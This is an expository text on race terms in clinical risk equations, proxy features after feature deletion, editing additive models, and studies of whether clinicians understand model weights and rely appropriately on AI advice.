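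The number could affect care. For *Automating Racism*, researchers interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients in 2019 and 2020 and recorded 14 visits. Clinicians who applied strict cut-offs steered low-scoring Black and Hispanic patients towards another caesarean. With a cut-off of 60%, for example, the woman above would qualify for labour only if she were white.

A version without race or ethnicity replaced the calculator in June 2021. Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2021) report in *Prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean in term gestations* that the new version has an AUROC of 0.75, the same as the old one, and excellent calibration, meaning predicted and observed rates agreed closely. These figures are for all women together, so they don't show whether the probabilities are accurate within each racial or ethnic group.

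The revision seems to have had little effect on care. *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025) found no change in how many eligible American women tried labour or gave birth vaginally, overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. Perhaps few clinicians had relied on the calculator, or some kept their old habits. Some of the seventeen clinicians interviewed did apply strict cut-offs, but we can't tell from so few how common this was.

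Among women who tried labour, 77.2% of white, 75.0% of Hispanic and 67.0% of Black women gave birth vaginally. Relative to white women, the log-odds differed by −0.12 for Hispanic women and −0.51 for Black women. These rates aren't adjusted for age or BMI, but they suggest that the old term of −0.680 was much too large for Hispanic women by then. The gap for Black women is still substantial, and if the other features don't account for it, the new calculator overestimates their chances.

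### Race in the kidney equation

The other equation estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), or how fast the kidneys filter blood, from creatinine, age and sex. The 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in earlier studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured GFR. The equation is a linear model of the logarithm of GFR, where this factor is a weight of 0.148.

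Some hospitals responded to criticism by leaving the factor out. In November 2021, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared this shortcut with fitting the equation again without race. They tested the results on 4,050 people with a directly measured GFR. The median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, were:

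| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Refitted without race, with cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

Refitting halved the error for Black participants but increased it for everyone else by about as much, so the gap between the groups stayed the same. Changing the share of Black participants in the training data also shifted error from one group to the other without narrowing the gap. Adding a second blood marker that depends less on race did reduce the gap. All four equations gave estimates within 30% of the measured value for at least 85% of the participants in each group.

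These differences matter near the threshold of 60, below which doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease. For a 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, the 2009 equation gives 67, or 58 with the race factor deleted, and the refitted equation gives 61. He would therefore be diagnosed only if the factor were deleted without refitting. For a white man of the same age and creatinine, the estimate rises from 58 with the 2009 equation to 61 with the refitted one, so he would lose his diagnosis.

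Inker and colleagues projected that the share of Black American adults with chronic kidney disease would rise from 14.3% to 17.8% if laboratories deleted the race factor, and to 16.3% if they used the refitted creatinine equation. More diagnoses could mean earlier treatment, but also overdiagnosis, and patients could lose access to drugs that are unsafe at a low GFR. The projections come from applying the equations to survey data from 1999 to 2002, so they don't show what happened to patients afterwards.

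### How a deleted feature can come back

Correlated features share weight, so when an analyst deletes one and retrains the model, its weight can shift to the others. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients. Intensive care kept the death rate to 6% among the 1,000 with asthma, compared with 12% among the other 9,000. Medication lists include an inhaler for 800 patients with asthma and 450 without. Among patients with the same asthma status, having an inhaler makes no difference to the risk.

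A logistic regression with both features has a weight of −0.76 on asthma and 0 on the inhaler. If the analyst deletes asthma and retrains, the weight on the inhaler becomes −0.42. The predicted risks are:

| Patients | Number | Original model | Asthma deleted, model retrained | Asthma weight set to 0 by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, inhaler | 800 | 6% | 8.2% | 12% |
| Asthma, no inhaler | 200 | 6% | 11.9% | 12% |
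| No asthma, inhaler | 450 | 12% | 8.2% | 12% |
| Neither | 8,550 | 12% | 11.9% | 12% |

If the hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it sends 1,000 patients home using the original model and 1,250 using the retrained one. The 1,250 include 450 whose risk the original model had estimated correctly. The fault now affects more people. It is also harder to see, because a doctor who looks for asthma in the list of weights won't find it and may not question a weight on inhalers.

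In ordinary linear regression, deleting x₁ from a model with two features changes the expected weight on x₀ to

β₀ + β₁ × cov(x₀, x₁) / var(x₀)

where β₀ and β₁ are the original weights. In an example from *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence for supervised regression and dynamical systems* (2023), the weights are −0.5 and 1, the covariance is 2.25 and the variance is 2. Deleting x₁ turns the weight on x₀ from −0.5 into +0.625. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) gives a linear example with two misleading features, where removing one raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1.

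Other features can preserve a disparity even without retraining. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an additive model with terms for some pairs of features to identify Americans who had had a heart attack. With the same cut-off for everyone, it identified 75.4% of the affected women and 89.0% of the affected men. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five runs.

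Setting every term that involved sex to zero reduced the gap to 4.3 points but increased false alarms. The model still had features that differ between men and women, such as height. Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that such proxies account for most of the gap, but by their own figures, deleting the sex terms removed two thirds of it. To reduce the gap to 1 point, they had to give men and women different constants, which means using sex again.

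### Changing a weight by hand

Setting the asthma weight to zero without retraining avoids the inhaler problem, as the last column of the table shows. But the model then predicts 1,200 deaths, although only 1,140 patients died. Among patients with asthma, it predicts 120 deaths instead of 60.

Caruana and colleagues limit the overall error by shifting each term so that it averages zero across the training patients and adjusting the constant to match. Removing a term then leaves the average prediction nearly unchanged. In the example, everyone would get a predicted risk of 11.2%, for a total of 1,122 predicted deaths. The predicted number of deaths among patients with asthma would still be almost twice the observed number.

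The mismatch isn't evidence against the edit here, because the 60 deaths occurred under intensive care and the hospital needs to know how many of these patients would die at home. If few patients with asthma went home, the records contain almost no information about their risk there. Medical knowledge suggests that the weight should be positive, but not how large it should be. Setting it to zero is a cautious compromise that treats asthma as neither protective nor dangerous.

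Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, suggest adding the missing information instead. If the model had an input for whether a patient had recently seen a lung specialist, retraining would probably make the weight on asthma positive. This repair is better when possible, but it requires a record of such visits and enough patients with asthma who had no early care.

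Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool for editing the curves of additive models and tried it with physicians. In the pneumonia model, they set the effect of asthma to zero. They also removed a sharp drop in predicted risk after age 100 by giving the oldest patients the same risk as slightly younger ones. The age edit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but it changed the classification of two of the 28 patients it affected. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge an edit that affects few patients.

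People sometimes also edit a model because they consider one kind of error worse than another. In a model of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a physician raised the predicted risk for children with very low blood pressure readings, although the lowest were probably measurement errors. The physician preferred a false alarm to a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that they might do the opposite in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms are more harmful.

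Experts may not agree on what counts as a fault. When seven data scientists tried the tool on a loan model, five thought one odd-looking curve made sense, but two of those five straightened it anyway. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The tool logs every edit and lets users undo it, which helps others check the changes but doesn't settle who should decide which edits to make.

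### What to test after a change

After a change, the analyst should compare predictions with outcomes again, separately for every group that the change could affect. In the inhaler example, that includes the 450 patients without asthma. The analyst should also recount the patients on each side of the cut-off, since a small shift in predicted risk can change many decisions.

If the analyst deleted a feature, it's worth checking how well the remaining features predict it. In the example, the inhaler feature alone identifies 80% of the patients with asthma and wrongly flags only 5% of the others, so the model can easily use it in place of asthma.

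The hospital also needs to check any explanations it shows to doctors. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) corrected models for racial disparities on three datasets, two of them medical. The corrections could substantially reorder the features that SHAP-style explanations ranked as most important, sometimes differently across racial groups.

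None of these checks shows whether the change helps patients. When an edit is meant to move predictions away from past outcomes, as with asthma, the hospital has to track patients' outcomes after it starts using the new model. It should also measure clinicians' decisions, which may stay the same when the formula changes, as the caesarean calculator shows.

### Whether explanations of a black box would find the same faults

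Critics could have objected to the race terms without seeing any weights, because the caesarean calculator asked about race on its form. Bin Tareaf and colleagues likewise identified two suspect features before they trained any models. One was an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, which many published models use to screen for past heart attacks, although doctors often make that diagnosis because of the heart attack. The other was a record of chest scans. Removing both features lowered the AUROC of all ten models they tested by about 0.05. For faults like these, a black box with a published list of features is almost as easy to criticise as a linear model.

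The asthma fault is different because asthma is a reasonable feature and only the sign of its weight was wrong. SHAP would probably have shown the same fault in a neural network by giving asthma a negative contribution for patients who had it. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) reports that post-hoc methods have exposed misleading patterns in clinical models, although researchers mostly apply them after training.

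Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested LIME and a general-purpose version of SHAP on their additive model, whose exact ranking of features by importance they could calculate. LIME put about 81% of feature pairs in the right order, and using more samples did not improve this much. SHAP got 86% right with 25 samples and about 93% with 500. The researchers say that LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten most important features, but their overlap score of 0.45 corresponds to about six correct features out of ten.

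This test of accuracy is useful, but it covers overall rankings, not the sign of a single feature. A method could rank asthma correctly and still get its direction wrong, or the reverse. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) comes closer to the question by adding misleading features to artificial data. On a random forest, a score for how badly the explanations misrepresented the model rose from 24 to 38 for SHAP and from 22 to 40 for LIME. The explanations were therefore less accurate when the data contained misleading features, which is when an auditor would need them most.

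Readable models have a clearer advantage in showing exactly what to change, but some repairs work equally well on a black box. In the heart attack study, boosted trees had almost the same gap between women and men as the additive model, and using a separate cut-off for each sex reduced the gap to about 1 point in both models.

Visible weights help correct a fault only if someone notices it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which covers 3,735 interactions between people and AI systems, found that SHAP-style explanations made analysts more confident but didn't improve their performance. Visible weights can even make it harder for people to notice a model's errors.

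## Testing whether readers understand the model

An intensive-care clinician quoted in *Before the Clinic* (2025) "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". With a linear model, the weights are always available, but people may still misread them. Researchers have tested this by showing people a model's weights and checking how well they could use them. People could usually tell whether changing an input would raise or lower the output, but they were much worse at saying by how much. In some experiments, the weights distracted them from the model's mistakes.

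### What counts as understanding

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counts its linear models as simulatable because the sign and size of each weight show what the feature contributes. By this definition, the models are interpretable whether or not readers understand them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that interpretability should be judged by people's behaviour. A designer can change the number of features or hide the weights, then measure whether people do better at a task.

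In the common tasks, readers predict the model's output, say how it changes with an input, or spot the model's mistakes. Using the invented model of death in hospital, researchers could show doctors the weights and ask them for a new patient's risk. They could then tell the doctors that an 80-year-old with a creatinine of 2 has a predicted risk of 21%, and ask what the model would predict if the patient were also confused.

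The right answer is 43%, and some wrong answers show which mistake the doctor made. A doctor who says 58% has multiplied the risk, instead of the odds, by the odds ratio of 2.72. A doctor who expects confusion to add the same 21 percentage points for the healthier 60-year-old will predict 26% instead of 12%. To test whether doctors spot mistakes in the data, the researcher could enter that 60-year-old's creatinine as 12 instead of 1.2, which raises the predicted risk from 5% to 99%.

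Many studies ask people whether they understand the model. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questionnaires with statements such as "I understand what the system is thinking". It also lists a study that asked participants which three factors most influenced a cancer diagnosis, a question that people can get wrong.

In a pilot described in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians rated several kinds of explanation for three patients. Overview plots from SHAP scored highest, with 4.5 out of 5 for clarity and usefulness. Another kind was statements like "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". A clinician could find that sentence clear and still wrongly conclude that treatment would lower the patient's risk by that much, so a clarity rating can't replace a test of understanding.

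### AI practitioners and small logistic models

For *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own employer, JP Morgan. These people should have found the task easy. Of the 46 who replied, 36 completed the training examples and answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

The survey showed two models side by side, each with a constant and two weights. One was a logistic regression and the other a linearised version of it, but the participants didn't know what kind of models they were. In each of six scenarios, they saw both models' outputs for a pair of feature values and then a change in one feature. They had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and whether it would move by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They could also answer "don't know" about the size.

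In two of the scenarios, the same feature increased by the same amount, which added 1.04 to the log-odds. This raised the logistic regression's output by 0.13 when it started at 0.09, and by 0.17 when it started at 0.69. The linearised model's output rose by 0.20 both times.

The direction of the change follows from the sign of the weight, and the success rate on this question was only 3 to 16 percentage points higher for the linearised models than for the logistic models (95% confidence interval). The size of the change was much harder to judge. For the logistic models, "don't know" was the most common answer, followed by wrong answers, and few were correct. For the linearised models, correct answers were the most common, and the success rate was 23 to 50 points higher.

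The participants hardly noticed this difference. When asked which model was easier to reason about, 13 chose the linearised model and one chose the logistic regression, but the most common answer was "neither".

The test was somewhat biased against logistic regression. Someone who reads a published model normally knows that it is logistic and can look up the formula, whereas these participants had to guess the curve from examples. They could use a calculator, but the instructions encouraged them to rely on intuition. In the two scenarios above, the linearised answer also matched one of the options exactly, while the logistic answer fell between two. The experiment therefore shows that people don't pick up the logistic curve from the weights and a few examples, but not that they would fail if they had the formula.

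### A straight line in place of the logistic curve

The linearised version replaces the logistic curve with a straight line:

p = 0.5 + score/5.2

The model outputs 0 if the result is below 0 and 1 if it is above 1. The number 5.2 gives the smallest total squared difference between this line and the logistic curve. The analyst only has to divide each weight by 5.2, without retraining the model. The weight of 1.0 on confusion becomes 0.19, so confusion adds 19 percentage points to the risk as long as the result stays between 0 and 1.

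| Patient | Confused | Logistic regression | Linearised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, creatinine 1 | No | 4.7% | 0% |
| Aged 60, creatinine 1 | Yes | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Aged 80, creatinine 2 | No | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Aged 80, creatinine 2 | Yes | 42.6% | 44.2% |

The simple rule works well for the 80-year-old. For the 60-year-old, the line gives −8% without confusion. The model replaces this with 0, so confusion adds 11.5 points instead of 19.

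Dervovic and colleagues tested linearising on public financial datasets. It reduced the AUROC by 0.003 or less and increased the average gap between predicted and observed rates by about 0.005. However, it turns every risk below about 7% into 0 and every risk above about 93% into 1. On some loan data, the linearised versions of more flexible additive models gave about 80% of cases an output of exactly 0 or 1.

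This is a bigger problem in medicine, where many important outcomes are rare. A linearised Centor score would give both patients with no signs and patients with one sign a 0% probability of strep, instead of 2% and 6%. A doctor could reasonably take 0% to mean that strep is impossible. Dervovic and colleagues suggest stopping the output just short of 0% and 100%, or using a flatter line, which covers more patients but fits the curve less well. A hospital could also keep the logistic regression for calculating risks and use the linearised weights only as a rough guide for patients in the middle of the range.

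### House prices and visible weights

A linear regression that predicts a price doesn't need a logistic curve, so people can add up its weights directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used such a model in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople recruited online in the United States. The participants used the model to help them estimate the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood.

The researchers randomly assigned people to a model with two features or one with eight, and either showed or hid the weights. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions were identical on ordinary apartments. Any difference in behaviour on these apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

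In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments. For each of the next twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which few buyers would want.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. The published test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other groups. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

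On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's excessive price. The later experiments tested possible reasons:

| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Effect of visible weights on correcting large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Nothing (real New York prices) | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before meeting the model | No clear effect |
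| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no clear effect with it |

The harm was smaller than the benefit for guessing the model's predictions. It was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations for the apartment with three bathrooms, and less consistent for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange layout. In the first two experiments, people may also have stuck too closely to their own guess of the model's prediction. The fourth experiment supports the distraction explanation, because the harm disappeared when a warning drew attention to the layout. The results for the eight-feature model with visible weights also fit distraction. Its users had the most information, but in the first two experiments they were the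 worst at guessing the model's predictions and estimating ordinary prices.

In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-feature model's weights started to give first estimates close to its predictions before seeing those predictions, probably because they had learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot. A doctor who knows a model's weights well might do the same, which would make the doctor's opinion less useful as an independent check.

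The experiments covered one model and one type of decision. The eight-feature model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, because that number is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some people may have thought this was an error and trusted the model less. People shown the two-feature model could see six facts that it ignored, and may have thought it too simple.

### Doctors reading additive models

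*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested twelve doctors from the anaesthesiology and intensive-care department of a German university hospital on a model that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The model had 34 curves for single features and 34 coloured maps for pairs of features.

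The researchers had already reduced the number of features so that doctors could review the model in a reasonable time. An additive model with 714 features had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.850 for the smaller model in the study. The same reduction lowered the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.848 to 0.794.

After watching a ten-minute video, each doctor worked through eight of the 68 graphs, four of which contradicted medical knowledge. For each graph, they read off the risk for a given value and found a value that matched a given risk. They answered yes or no to statements such as "A breathing rate of 35 per minute goes with a lower risk of death than a rate of 30." Finally, they decided whether to keep the graph in the model and rated how certain they were that they understood it.

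The doctors read 91% of the values correctly, and most of their mistakes were rounding problems or readings from the neighbouring step of the curve. They judged 83% of the 360 statements correctly. Guessing would get half of them right, so 83% is the expected score for doctors who knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. When the doctors rated their own understanding, the median answer was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels. Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that doctors can interpret these models but may overestimate how well they do so.

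Jagged curves, steps too narrow to see, faint colours on the maps and strange risks at extreme values made the graphs harder to read. Several doctors said straight-line relationships were easy to read, which is encouraging for ordinary logistic regression.

Understanding the graphs didn't help the doctors agree on which ones to keep. Their agreement was 0.01, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Some doctors kept most graphs and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge.

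The doctors also never had to turn what they read into a probability. The questionnaire gave risks as base-10 log-odds, so a value of −0.154 would multiply a patient's odds of dying by 0.70. But the paper converts the model's baseline of −2.48 into a probability of 7.71%, which is correct only for natural logarithms. If the graphs also used natural logarithms, −0.154 would multiply the odds by 0.86 instead. A doctor could answer every question correctly without knowing which base the graphs used.

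These percentages are only rough because they come from twelve doctors in one department. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did little to check how well those statements measured understanding.

### Doctors and odds ratios

Hospitals give doctors odds ratios more often than curves. *Medicine Residents' Understanding of the Biostatistics and Results in the Medical Literature* (Windish, Huot and Green, 2007) tested 277 doctors in specialist training at 11 programmes in Connecticut. On multiple-choice questions about clinical cases, 82% correctly interpreted a relative risk (or risk ratio), but only 39% correctly interpreted an odds ratio, and 37% an odds ratio from a regression with several features, the kind that logistic regression produces.

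More experienced doctors may not do any better. *A comparative cross-sectional assessment of statistical knowledge of faculty* (Hayat, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) surveyed teachers at American health schools in 2017. Of 117 respondents from medical schools, 45 (38%) interpreted an odds ratio correctly, their lowest score on the eight questions. The question had three possible answers and an option to skip, so someone guessing would have been right 33% of the time. Yet 68% of the same group said they understood all the statistical expressions on a list. Public-health teachers did much better, with 72% correct.

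Only 5.5% of the invited medical teachers took part. Hayat and colleagues suspect that the participants knew more statistics than those who didn't take part, so the true score for medical teachers overall could be even lower. Each survey also had only one or two questions about odds ratios, and their wording may have affected the scores.

*Performance of Orthopaedic Shoulder and Elbow Surgeons on a Biostatistical Knowledge Examination* reports a later test, in which interpreting a relative risk was again among the surgeons' best results. Doctors seem more comfortable with a feature multiplying a risk than with it multiplying the odds. This is another reason to print predicted risks for a few example patients.

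### What carries over to clinicians

Most people can read the sign of a weight correctly, so doctors probably can too. But few doctors can interpret an odds ratio, so they are probably no better than AI practitioners at judging how far a logistic regression's output will move when an input changes. This matters less if the doctor has software that calculates the risk and recalculates it when an input is changed, rather than only a printed table of weights or odds ratios.

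None of the three experiments tested a linear SVM. As in the house-price model, each feature adds a fixed amount to the SVM's score, so doctors could probably predict the score of a small SVM quite well. But the score has no familiar unit. If the hospital converts it into a probability by Platt scaling, which uses a logistic curve, doctors would face the same difficulty that Dervovic and colleagues found.

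It is less clear whether visible weights would also distract doctors from a model's mistakes. An experienced doctor should notice a creatinine of 12 in a healthy-looking patient more easily than a layperson notices a third bathroom. But doctors often have less time, and their patients' records contain far more than eight facts. Until someone tests this with doctors, it seems sensible to show a warning when a patient's values are unusual for the training data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own estimate first and hiding the weights until they request them.

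These experiments mostly tested whether people can read a model mechanically, not whether they mistake a weight for a cause. A hospital that wants to test whether readers understand its own model should therefore add a question about treatment, such as whether a drug that only removed creatinine from the blood would lower the patient's risk of dying. It should also use the display doctors will have at work, since a doctor who fails with a table of odds ratios may do well with a calculator.

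## Measuring whether clinicians trust the model and use it well

A doctor can read every weight correctly and still follow the model too often or too rarely. Researchers measure three things that are easy to confuse. Stated trust is what clinicians report on a questionnaire, for example when they rate a tool from 1 to 7. Agreement is how often their decisions match the model's advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Patients benefit from appropriate reliance, but it is the hardest of the three to measure, because researchers have to know the right answer for every patient and include cases where the model's advice is wrong.

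### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose doctors use a model to help them decide whether to admit each of 100 patients, and the model is right about 80 of them. A designer then adds explanations to the display. With invented numbers, the results could look like this:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (out of 7) | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Times doctors followed right advice (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
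| Times doctors followed wrong advice (of 20) | 12 | 18 |
| Agreement with the model | 84% | 94% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 78% |

Trust rises by one point and agreement by 10 percentage points. But the doctors accept six more wrong recommendations and four more right ones, so they make two more mistakes overall. Researchers who measured only trust or agreement would wrongly conclude that the explanations helped.

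### The Centor score and an AI tool for strep throat

The Centor score, which adds up a few signs of strep throat, is a linear model that many clinicians already know. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared it with an AI tool that analyzes photographs of the throat. The participants were 121 American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Each judged eight written cases, each with a photograph. For the first four, they saw a version of the score that also counts age. For the other four, they saw the AI's result with one of three kinds of support: figures on the AI's accuracy, a bar chart of how much four visible signs (such as pus and redness) contributed, or photographs of similar cases.

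| | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with feature contributions | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (out of 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Stated understanding (out of 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Strep recognised when present | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Strep ruled out when absent | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
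| Patients without strep referred for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

The clinicians trusted the score more than the AI with feature contributions, but they diagnosed more accurately with the AI. Gomez and colleagues write that the AI influenced people who said they trusted it less.

The improvement in accuracy is hard to interpret, however. The AI was a mock-up whose verdicts the researchers had written by hand. Every verdict was correct, so clinicians who agreed with it were always right, and the results don't show whether they would have caught a mistake. The clinicians also always used the Centor score first, and on different patients, so practice or easier cases could explain part of the gain.

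The two displays also gave different kinds of advice. The AI labelled each patient "positive" or "negative", whereas the score gave a likelihood of 11–17% for the patients who had strep and 5–10% for those who didn't. Gomez and colleagues counted a diagnosis of strep as agreement with the higher range. But a clinician who believes a patient has a 17% chance of strep should answer "negative", because strep is still unlikely. Anyone who trusted the score completely would have missed every case, and clinicians using it recognised only 10%. The result is therefore weak evidence that people decide better with an opaque tool than with a readable score.

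After adjustment for experience and profession, clinicians rated their trust in the AI with feature contributions 0.24 points lower than their trust in the Centor score, a small but statistically significant difference. Their stated understanding of the two didn't differ significantly, so the score's readability probably wasn't the main reason they trusted it more. Gomez and colleagues attribute the extra trust to familiarity with the score and to its endorsement by bodies such as the American College of Physicians.

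Lower trust also led to more testing. When the clinicians used feature contributions, they wanted to test 51% of the patients who didn't have strep, compared with 30% when they used the score. These tests look wasteful only because the AI happened to be right every time. The clinicians didn't know that, and ordering a cheap test is a sensible response to an unfamiliar tool.

### A diabetes scale beside a model

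Instead of comparing a familiar scale with a new model, Kovalchuk, Kopanitsa and colleagues (2020), in *Three-stage intelligent support of clinical decision making*, showed physicians both at once. The model used boosted trees and six features to predict whether a patient would develop type 2 diabetes within five years. The scale was FINDRISK, an eight-item questionnaire based on a logistic regression. Nineteen physicians in St Petersburg rated an average of 30 past cases each, on a scale from 1 to 5:

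| What the physicians saw | Agreed with the prediction | Understood it | Would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 4.11 | 4.40 | 4.08 |
| Model and FINDRISK | 3.75 | 4.16 | 3.87 |
| Model, FINDRISK and SHAP explanation | 3.90 | 4.20 | 3.87 |

The researchers had expected the fullest display to get the highest ratings and the model alone the lowest. They now think that physicians who saw only the model trusted it blindly, and that seeing the standard scale, FINDRISK, made others more critical. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that FINDRISK predicts the risk over ten years and the model over five, so the two figures should differ even when both are right. A physician who overlooked this would see a contradiction and trust the model less.

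More criticism is useful only if it targets the model's mistakes. The physicians disagreed with the model in 13% of cases, and according to the records, the model was right in 66% of those. In testing, the model was right for 70% of patients. If it was equally accurate on the survey cases, 70% of predictions rejected at random would have been right, so the physicians did little or no better than chance. Kovalchuk and colleagues don't break these figures down by display, so we can't tell whether the scale helped.

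The differences in the ratings are also less certain than they look, because the published confidence intervals seem to treat every answer as independent, although all the answers came from 19 people. In interviews afterwards, some physicians welcomed the reference to a standard scale, although one thought the scale might lack the data to assess risk properly. But the ratings were lower when the scale was on the screen. Whether clinicians ask for a feature therefore does not reliably predict how they will respond to it.

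### Stated trust in post-hoc explanations

Most of the other research is about post-hoc explanations of models that people can't read directly. Unlike a linear model's weights, these explanations can misdescribe the model, so the research applies only indirectly to linear models. But a SHAP chart looks much like a list of each variable's contribution to a linear model's prediction, and clinicians may well react to both the same way.

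*Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a 2020 survey by Diprose and colleagues in which physicians trusted a hypothetical risk calculator's predictions more when they understood and could explain its logic, and did not trust them when they didn't understand it. The association could run in either direction, since people who already like a tool may also be more willing to say they understand it.

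Experiments have had more mixed results. For *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) searched the literature up to March 2023 and found ten studies with practising clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two, depending on factors such as the form of explanation. These counts are only a rough guide, because one study had 295 participants and another had two, one didn't clearly report its number, and the reviewers rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten.

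Two of the ten studies are informative because they measured more than trust. Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians X-rays with diagnostic advice. Marks on the image that explained the advice helped doctors without specialist training in radiology diagnose more accurately, but had no meaningful effect on their confidence. Naiseh and colleagues studied 41 practitioners who worked with chemotherapy prescriptions. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but didn't help them spot the incorrect ones, and some participants skipped explanations they found long or redundant. So neither clinicians' confidence nor their willingness to accept advice is a reliable measure of how well they use it.

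Researchers still measure trust far more often than safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, counts 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, of which 24 reported an increase. Only six studies measured safety. Two reported positive results, two reported negative results, one reported mixed results and one found no effect.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation for a neural network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. An attribution lists how much each feature contributed to the prediction. A counterfactual shows which changes would have lowered the prediction, and a rule gives conditions that are enough to produce it. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians rated, from −2 to +2, whether each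 explanation had increased their trust in the model. The average ratings were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules.

This is mildly encouraging for linear models because they provide attributions automatically. Of the 39 participants, 30 preferred to see only the most important features. A short list is quicker to read, but with 55 features it could easily leave out the one that is wrong.

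Brown and colleagues recommend attributions as the main explanation in hospitals. Their results show that clinicians like attributions, but not that they make better decisions with them. In all five cases, the model had called the patient high-risk and an expert had checked that the patient looked high-risk, so participants never had a reason to reject a prediction. After seeing the explanations, participants re-ranked the features they considered important, changing an average of 0.8 places after an attribution, but it is unknown whether the new rankings were better.

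### Decisions with right and wrong advice

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to include advice that is wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, did this with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right one. They then saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, either with or without a written explanation, and could revise their answer. The recommendations were right 73% of the time. The table gives the average probability that students assigned to the right drug after seeing the advice:

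| | No explanation | With explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

Spreading the points evenly would give the right drug 20% of them. Students who got wrong advice gave it less than that even without an explanation, so most of the harm probably came from the advice itself. The explanation mattered more for students who had been right at first. After wrong advice, they gave the right drug 35.7% of the points without an explanation and 21.3% with one.

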